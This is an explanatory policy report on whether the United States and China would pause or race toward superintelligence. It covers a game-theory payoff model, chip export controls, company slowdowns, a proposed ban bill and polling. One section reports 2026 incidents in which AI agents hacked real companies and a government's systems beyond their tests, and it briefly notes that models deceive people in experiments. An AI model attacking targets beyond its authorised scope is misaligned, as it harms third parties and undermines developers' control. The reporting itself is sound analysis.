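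- **Technological uncertainty, σ.** A larger σ means that luck matters more. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to *m* = 10.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, while one that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Racing also speeds a state up as much as a 0.15 increase in capability would. When both states make the same choice, a leader ahead by Δ in capability wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is 50 percent at parity. With σ = 0.1, a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time.

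If *s* is a state's own safety level and *r* is its rival's, its expected payoff is:

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

For example, two equal states might have *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 2. A win is then worth 1, losing safely 0 and a catastrophe −2. If the United States races while China pauses, the American payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2) = 0.45. The other payoffs are calculated the same way, again with the American number first.

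| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| **US races** | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

This is a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to pause if the other pauses (0.50, against 0.45 for racing) and to race if the other races (0.13, against −0.06 for pausing). At *C* = 1, racing against a pausing rival would be worth 0.57, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

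The point at which pausing becomes better depends on what the rival does. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* be 0.15/σ. Rearranged slightly, the conditions in Roussel and colleagues' appendix are:

- If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.15(*C* + 1) ≥ *W* × *L* × (1 − exp(−*B*)).
- If the rival races, pausing is better when 0.15(*C* + 1) ≥ 0.85 × *W* × *L* × (exp(*B*) − 1).

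The left-hand side is the risk of racing, a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe (−*C*) instead of a win (1). The right-hand side is the gain from racing, which makes victory more likely. Each condition applies to both the leader and the follower, who have different values of *L*, so there are four thresholds.

At parity with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, *L* is 0.5 and *B* is 1.5. Pausing is better once *C* reaches 1.59 if the rival pauses, but only once *C* reaches 8.86 if the rival races. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's *L* falls to 0.12 and the follower's rises to 0.88. The thresholds divide the possible values of *C* into four "strategic worlds", as Roussel and colleagues call them. The figures in the table are calculated from their formulas.

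| World | Stable outcome | *C* at parity | *C* with a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| **Trust** | Both pause, or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
| **Subversion** | Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. At parity with *W* = 0.7, a joint pause is stable from 0.81, and a joint race stops being stable at 5.91. A larger role for luck has a similar effect. If *W* is 1 but σ is 0.2, the thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners improves the odds less.

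In the Subversion world, the leader is likely to win even if it is careful, so it does not want to add a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency in people. Participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, though they were playing a game with no national interests at stake. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technologies, suggests that followers are more patient when they are weak or only moderately hostile, and avoid using a risky technology until they have caught up.

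Placing the United States and China in one of these worlds would require a value for Δ, and nobody knows how to convert a lead of six or seven months into one. The value matters because, at *C* = 2, equal states could agree to pause and have no reason to cheat, while a follower 0.2 behind would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped.

### What a politician's belief changes

A president acts on what he believes *C* to be, whatever its true value. Suppose the two states are equal, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both presidents believe *C* is 1, each will race even if he is sure the other will pause. If both believe it is 2, they can agree to pause and keep the agreement out of self-interest. If both believe it is 10, they don't need an agreement, because each will pause whatever the other does.

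Between these extremes, the more a president fears catastrophe, the less he needs to trust his rival before pausing. At *C* = 2, he should pause only if he is at least 79 percent sure that his rival will. At *C* = 5, he needs to be only 20 percent sure. Better inspections and a greater fear of AI can therefore partly substitute for each other.

If a president believes *C* is 5 but knows that his rival believes it is 1, he knows the rival will race, and his best reply is to race too. Stopping would be in his interest only if he could convince the rival or had a large enough lead to pause alone.

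A president also has to think a catastrophe is reasonably likely. If racing brought the same gain in speed but only a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, a joint pause between equals would require *C* to be at least 6.8. At 1 percent, *C* would have to be about 38. A president who thinks human extinction would be terrible but very unlikely may well race.

Becoming convinced that superintelligence is possible can also make a politician either more or less willing to pause, because it will probably raise his estimates of both *W* and *C*. For a given risk, the value of *C* + 1 needed for a pause rises in proportion to *W*. News of a dramatic advance could therefore make a government more willing to race, while an accident in which AI escapes control should make it more willing to stop.

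Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising. They point to a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, and to the Biden administration's order that year requiring developers to share safety test results. Twenty-eight countries also signed a declaration about catastrophic risks at Britain's AI safety summit, and several governments then set up AI safety institutes. These events show that concern had spread from researchers to governments, but signing a declaration requires little sacrifice, and none of these governments gave up any AI progress. Washington and Beijing were reluctant to slow down in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that both saw *C* as low, *W* as high or each other as untrustworthy.

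### How much the model can bear

The model shows that a state can have selfish reasons to pause, but it is a much weaker guide to whether any real state has reached that point.

The 15 percent risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. No survey covered the extra risk created by a national race. They use the same figure to set how much speed a state gains by racing, although a reckless shortcut might save very little time or a great deal.

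Pausing is also more attractive in the model than it would be in reality. If both states pause in the model, they still reach superintelligence, one of them still wins, and the chance of catastrophe is zero. This describes slow, perfectly careful development better than it describes a lasting halt. A government that expected a pause to become permanent would have to value it differently, because nobody would receive the winner's payoff.

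The states in the model also choose only once, whereas real governments could watch each other and change course. If they did, Roussel and colleagues expect that pausing would make sense until further safety work brought smaller gains than getting ahead of the rival. A pause would therefore be hardest to maintain in the last months before superintelligence.

In the model, each state is also a single player with fixed aims. An American president, however, faces elections and may be out of office when the benefits of a pause arrive. The model leaves out other countries, and Roussel and colleagues expect that including them would make pausing less attractive. The modeled contest ends when the first superintelligence is built, although the loser might go on to build its own and lose control of it.

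The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. This is a reason to look closely at the choice of 15 percent and at the claim that a moratorium "may be closer than commonly assumed," but it does not affect the algebra, which anyone can check.

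### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues make a broader case against racing that does not depend on exact payoffs. They think a country that starts a race could be overtaken by its rival, end up at war, or lose control of its own AI. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one by Roussel and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

An American sprint that drew China into the race could create the very rival that overtook the United States.

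A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up military AI and leave commanders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Because AI is hard to count, each side might also enter a war expecting to win.

Rendall and colleagues are less worried than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack an American AI project in the near future. They think most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over something it doesn't believe in. The disbelief that keeps governments from slowing down may therefore also be keeping them from attacking each other. Rendall and colleagues expect the danger to grow if one side's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan, which makes much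 of the world's supply of advanced chips, would make any such crisis worse.

Rendall and colleagues consider the third risk, loss of control, the worst. A race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. It also gives the least careful developer the most influence over what happens to everyone, because if ten developers judge the danger differently and nine hold back, the tenth can still cause a catastrophe.

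The best reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that a large lead buys time for safety. Roussel and colleagues' model gives it some support. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if both states race. If a leader with a lead of 0.2 pauses while the follower races, the follower wins 38 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 1 percent. With no lead, pausing alone reduces it only to 12 percent.

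But the leader gets this benefit only by pausing. The calculation therefore supports protecting a lead and being ready to use it to pause, but gives little support for racing all the way to the end. The reply also leaves out the risk of war, which a large American lead might increase.

Rendall and colleagues would rather see each country share what it learns about controlling AI, which it can do without trusting its rival to pause. No state gains if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

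Sharing safety methods could still undermine an agreement to pause. Suppose two equal states both believe that *C* is 5, and better methods cut the risk from racing from 15 to 5 percent without slowing either state down. If they were going to race anyway, the world would be much safer. But if they had agreed to pause, both would now have a reason to break the agreement, because a joint pause would now be stable only if *C* were at least 6.8.

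## Which way is the United States being pushed?

Since January 2025 President Trump has tried to help American AI companies go faster, mostly so that they stay ahead of other countries. By the end of 2026 the heads of leading companies were asking the government to help slow them down, and most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too quickly. So far, the push for speed has affected federal policy much more than the push to slow down.

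### Policy since January 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden order that had required developers to share their safety test results. Three days later he signed an order that made "global AI dominance" the goal of American policy. He named no rival in it and complained mainly about regulation and ideological bias in AI systems.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much more explicit about competition. The White House titled it *Winning the Race* and compared the contest to the space race. The plan lists more than 90 steps for federal agencies, including faster permits for data centres and help for companies that export American AI to allies. It presents China as a rival and calls for the United States to counter Chinese influence over international standards. It also includes some safety work, such as research into how AI models reach their answers and government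 tests of frontier models for national-security risks.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, instructing the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-driven research. He compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and described a race for technological dominance, again without naming China. The mission uses AI to speed up science, and private companies still build the frontier models, so it is not the crash programme to reach AGI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended.

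The next month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that companies could not win a race against the country's adversaries if they had to follow 50 different sets of rules.

Trump also has economic reasons to want to speed up AI. Hindustan Times notes that heavy investment in AI has been driving the American economy. In August 2026 Trump said communities that reject data centres risk becoming "backwards and poor", and in November he threatened to penalise American companies that build them overseas. With these worries, he would want more data centres even if China had no AI industry.

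### Selling chips to a rival

Chip export controls are the American policy aimed most directly at China. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022 to keep advanced AI from China's armed forces, and tightened them a year later. Trump has both tightened and loosened them. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy Biden's limits. By August it was allowing those sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200, this time for 25 percent.

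Officials cited rivalry with China to justify both banning chip sales to it and allowing them. Supporters of bans said that Chinese companies would use the chips to catch up. Supporters of sales said that Chinese developers who could buy American chips would stay dependent on them, whereas a ban would remove the strongest competitor of Huawei, a Chinese chip designer, from its home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece, presents the Huawei point as the best argument against tighter controls.

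China seems to have received very few chips through permitted sales. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. In August the company said its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But Chinese companies were getting American computing power by smuggling chips or renting them in foreign data centres.

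The government also briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in 2026. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from using them, so the suspension presumably affected customers in other countries most. It limited who could use the models but did not slow the development of new ones.

A scandal at Nvidia then strengthened the case for tighter controls. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling chips to China, and had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department restricted chip shipments to the Southeast Asian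 data centres that Chinese companies rent, and put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's Republican chairman wanted the door to China "slammed shut". Huang said in his opening statement that until recently he had not seen clearly enough where Nvidia stood in geopolitics (quoted in KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*).

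Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the president. In early December lawmakers were negotiating over several bills that they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would, in its latest version, permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.
- **The Chip Security Act** would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors are and report suspected smuggling.
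- **The MATCH Act** would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment for China.
- **The Remote Access Security Act** would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips in foreign data centres.

Three China-focused measures were already candidates for the defence bill when Beijing denounced the effort in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). A similar attempt failed in 2025. After Huang met Trump, the final defence bill left out a measure that would have given American buyers priority for chips.

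This attempt looks stronger. The Republican leaders of both chambers expected new limits, and they have a reason to write them before Democrats take over Congress in January. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65 percent. He isn't a neutral forecaster, but Trump wants the military spending in the same bill, which gives him a reason not to veto it.

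Tighter chip controls also appeal to people who disagree about how fast the United States should develop AI. Those who want to race hope the controls will hold China back, while some who want to slow down hope to preserve a lead large enough for the United States to do so without falling behind. This is probably why the chip bills are much closer to becoming law than any limit on American developers.

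### Trump refuses to slow down

In mid-September Trump rejected an AI slowdown that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for days earlier. At his golf resort in Ireland, he gave reporters his slogan about winning AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

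Trump refused partly because of competition and partly because he did not believe the warnings. He said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, according to *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026). In terms of the model by Roussel and colleagues, he thought the winner's advantage was large and the danger of a catastrophe was small. Proof that China was slowing down would weaken only the first of his reasons.

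Later that month he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said, in a speech reported in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". His claim of a large lead is in tension with his refusal to slow down, because a country that is far ahead can pause with the least risk.

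On 29 September Trump accepted some voluntary restraint on AI. He and leading technology executives agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety standards that includes independent audits of whether AI systems work as intended. Their purpose was safety rather than rivalry with China. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications wherever the law allowed, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI as Concerns Mount* (2026). The audits might catch a faulty system, but a company could pass them and still train a stronger model as fast as it liked.

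### Accidents and company pauses

Several accidents in 2026 gave the government reasons to slow down. After OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, other companies disclosed similar break-ins, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists by date:

- **30 July:** Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
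- **5 August:** Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. A wrong setting had given the model access to the internet.
- **18 September:** Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a security test. It had guessed passwords in one case and found login details in public files in the other two. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.
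- **28 September:** The research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently say whose they were.

The Meta and Google cases began with tests of how well the models could hack, so the models did not start hacking unprompted. But they attacked real targets, and their developers failed to contain them. That is good evidence that companies cannot yet reliably control powerful agents, though it doesn't show that the agents wanted to escape or would resist being switched off.

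The companies reacted more strongly than the president. In September Amodei asked the industry in an essay to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" also called for a slowdown. On 28 September OpenAI stopped the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. He delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said he would extend the delay if safety work had not advanced enough by then. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Of the two measures, only the training delay slows the growth of capabilities.

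Some supporters of a halt overstated this delay. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models. In fact, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that AI would bring great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

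Six weeks is a long time in an industry where, as Amodei points out, American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work. A company working at double speed could stop for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic delayed only the initial training of one model and continued its other work.

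### What the companies want from the law

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes five rules that Amodei asked Congress for in his second essay. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The government could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and safety measures had not kept up.

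The waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results. Anthropic plans to try a wait of its own, but for only 14 days. Amodei is therefore asking for a legally required delay more than four times as long as the one his company will accept alone. He has a competitive reason to, since rivals could use their models immediately while Anthropic waited. He welcomed the White House accord but made a similar point about it, saying that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public in danger.

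Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay within hours. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they wanted "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss such warnings as exaggerated or self-serving. Anthropic would indeed benefit from a law that made its competitors bear costs it already bears. It had also just gone public, and its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the essay, although they were recovering from a fall the week before. But if the company only wanted an advantage, asking for a law that let officials block its own products would be a strange risk.

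Amodei accepts the race with China. He wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese companies from renting American chips remotely, so that American developers have time to be careful. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and use part of it for safety, except that Amodei wants to start using it now.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

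Some members of Congress want to go much further. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing such AI and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public.

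The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, change its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Existing models can already deceive people in experiments, so a strict regulator might ban systems far weaker than superintelligence, while a lenient one might count only deception so severe that the rule had little effect. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes the same difficulty with superintelligence itself, because someone would have to decide when a broad set of improvements had become too much. The government could break up a company that violated the law, and executives could go to prison for decades.

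Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the US pause would not depend on those agreements succeeding. Steinhauser, who supports action on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted something more measured.

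On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He cited the Australian prime minister's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system, and a British report of more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months. The Australian case fits his argument about losing control of AI. The British figures are weaker support for a ban, since people still choose the targets of AI-assisted attacks, and better defences might stop them without a halt. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when the new Congress begins.

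### What voters said

Sanders also appealed to public opinion, which had seemed clear after the midterm elections of 3 November. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Ballotpedia, which tracks ballot measures. (Sanders said 46 of 47.) Polls differed widely on how much AI had mattered.

*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal found AI at the bottom of the list of what drove votes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes bans on data centres, collected several of the other results.

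| Survey | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **CNN exit poll** | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| **Cygnal, after the election** | What drove their vote | 1% AI, the lowest option |
| **New York Times/Siena, October** | The most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% AI and data centres |
| **Gallup** | How AI and data centres compared with other issues | 10th of 11, ahead of climate change |
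| **AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults** | Whether AI was developing too quickly | 64% yes |

The CNN and Cygnal figures can both be right, because a voter can have several major concerns but only one main concern. Suppose 56 out of 100 voters call AI a crucial or major factor, but each of them cares slightly more about the cost of living. CNN's figure would include all 56, but none of them would name AI as what drove their vote. The Cato Institute notes that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

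CNN's question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of human extinction could both have answered "crucial". The answers don't show that AI changed anyone's vote, either. In Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, people who called the issue crucial or major were more likely to vote Democratic, but many of them may already have been Democrats.

The low figures mean that few people will change sides over AI alone, even though many are unhappy with the government's approach. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about eight in ten thought that keeping humans in control of it should be an important government priority. Cygnal's own respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Politicians could probably either regulate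 AI or ignore it without losing many votes.

Two rival networks, one for stronger AI rules and one backed by Silicon Valley investors, spent more than $50 million on campaigns in nearly 50 races. Their television and online advertisements mostly avoided the topic of AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*).

### Why a vote against a data centre is not a vote for a halt

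Local votes went heavily against data centres, but they took place in a small and unusual set of communities. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Twenty-one of the approved measures were in Ohio. Some were outright bans, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Such votes usually happen where people have already organised against a project, so the results are weak evidence about the average American town.

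Many of the objections were also local, such as worries about electricity prices, water and the environment. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody worked. Someone with these complaints might be happy for a company to train the same model in another state. Conversely, someone who fears superintelligence might welcome a data centre that ran hospital software.

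Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings. That seems likely, since 58 percent of Ohio voters said AI would hurt society. But harm to society includes lost jobs and more surveillance, and many people who fear those would prefer retraining or privacy laws to a ban on building stronger models.

The measures would not produce a halt even if their supporters wanted one. Companies can build elsewhere, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. A national moratorium like the one Sanders supports would slow frontier AI by limiting the growth of compute, but companies could keep training new models in their existing data centres. The AP-NORC poll is more relevant to a halt, but a slowdown could satisfy the 64 percent who think AI is developing too quickly.

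Opposition to data centres gives politicians of both parties a reason to be less friendly to the industry. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres before the election, in which Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

### What has changed in law

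As of 3 December 2026, American law set no limit on how capable an AI system a company could build, and no federal law required safety tests before a company trained or released a frontier model. Trump's orders direct federal agencies, and the White House accord is not binding. The November chip rule has legal force, but it restricts exports, and the administration that wrote it could loosen it again. The chip bills would make some restrictions much harder for a president to trade away.

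States have gone further. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, so more laws of this kind are likely. The Cato Institute complains that one state's law can become a national rule in practice, because a company is unlikely to build a separate frontier model for each state. Only Congress or the courts can remove these laws, so Trump cannot undo them by executive order.

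More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a frontier AI bill she wrote with a Republican colleague who has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would override only weaker state laws and would make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI. This would make a dangerous kind of progress more visible, but would not necessarily slow it.

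Democrats will have 56 senators in January, so a safety bill will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him will take 67 senators and 290 representatives, assuming every member votes. Democrats will be 11 votes short of that in the Senate and about 31 short in the House, where they have won at least 259 seats. The conservative commentator Bill O'Reilly would be surprised if Trump vetoed an AI law, but he is guessing. Republicans would find it harder to vote no after an accident that hurt people, and Garekar thought in September that major safety legislation was unlikely before such an accident.

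## What does China want, and what have the two governments agreed?

American politicians who refuse to slow AI down usually cite competition with China. Slowing down would mostly give away the American lead if China is racing for superintelligence regardless of what the United States does. But if China mainly wants a richer economy and its own chips, it could accept limits on the most powerful systems without giving up much it cares about.

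### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

The clearest evidence of a race comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was certain and superintelligence was the real goal. In his roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years.

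Wu was speaking at Alibaba's own cloud conference, to customers who might rent more computing power if they believed him. His roadmap isn't Chinese government policy, just as Mark Zuckerberg's essays aren't American government policy, although the Communist Party has far more influence over Alibaba than Washington has over Meta.

The party's own plans are less clear. A national plan from 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, a group of the party's most senior leaders, called in a single sentence for attention to AGI and to preventing risks. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. Both statements came before the American argument for racing became prominent in 2024, so Washington did not create China's wish to lead in AI. But neither set up a crash programme to build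 superintelligence.

The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is much more specific, and it is about using AI. It aims for 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, in areas from factories to public services, but has no target date for AGI. China could meet both adoption targets with models well behind the frontier, as long as they were cheap and reliable.

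Chinese developers are already good at selling cheap models. OpenRouter is a service through which programmers can use many companies' models. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* reports that Chinese models handled about 57 trillion of the 115 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) that OpenRouter processed in the week to 6 September 2026. It was the 19th week in a row that they had handled more tokens than American models. OpenRouter suits programmers who shop around on price, so its figures probably overstate China's share of the world market.

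China's state spending on chips has more than one possible explanation. In 2024 China set up a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) fund for its chip industry, its third such fund. A government racing for superintelligence would want its own chips, but so would one that feared losing access to foreign ones. The analyst Lizzi C. Lee, quoted in Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), thinks each government wants to stop the other from gaining a "tech chokepoint" over it.

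China's choices are more revealing when speed and independence conflict. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that there had been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If he is right, China is giving up computing power now to be independent later, whereas a government that expected the race to be decided within a few years would buy every powerful chip it could get. China may be giving up less than it appears to, because Chinese companies could also rent or smuggle American chips. Bessent also had a reason to play down Chinese demand, since his government was being criticized for selling the chips at all.

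China competes in military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can make decisions faster than their enemies. This goal is dangerous in its own way, but it does not require superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The public evidence supports this, but China's position could change. The Communist Party could quickly redirect the country's companies, some of which already aim to build superintelligence. A secret programme is also possible, though it would need a lot of chips, which China is short of.

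### What the Foreign Ministry said about a slowdown

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and other American executives agreed, many news reports said Beijing had rejected the idea, but the Foreign Ministry's own words were less clear.

On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. That wording is from the English version by China's state news agency, Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In the Chinese version, in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), he criticises people who spread "threat narratives". According to OhmyNews, a Reuters reporter had asked him about both the slowdown and the claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States. Guo may therefore have been objecting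 to people who call China a threat at least as much as to people who call AI one.

The next day he sounded more worried about AI itself. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said the speed of AI development made it more important "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He mentioned a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists types of risk and recommends ways to deal with them. He also said no single country or company could find effective solutions and the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules.

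Guo didn't agree to a slowdown in either answer or announce any limit on what Chinese developers could build, but he also didn't say that China would refuse a slowdown on equal terms. His answers would fit a government that was worried about AI, but also one that wanted to look responsible without giving anything up.

China has an interest in working through the UN, where it can win support from countries that resent American control of AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

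### Why a slowdown can look like a trap

Amodei's proposal had conditions. According to OhmyNews, the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed, and it should meanwhile tighten its chip controls and crack down on distillation. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Business Standard.

The suspicion has some basis. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries agree to halve their pace. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs 14 months instead of seven to reach the current American level. If both countries stop instead, China stays behind for as long as the halt lasts.

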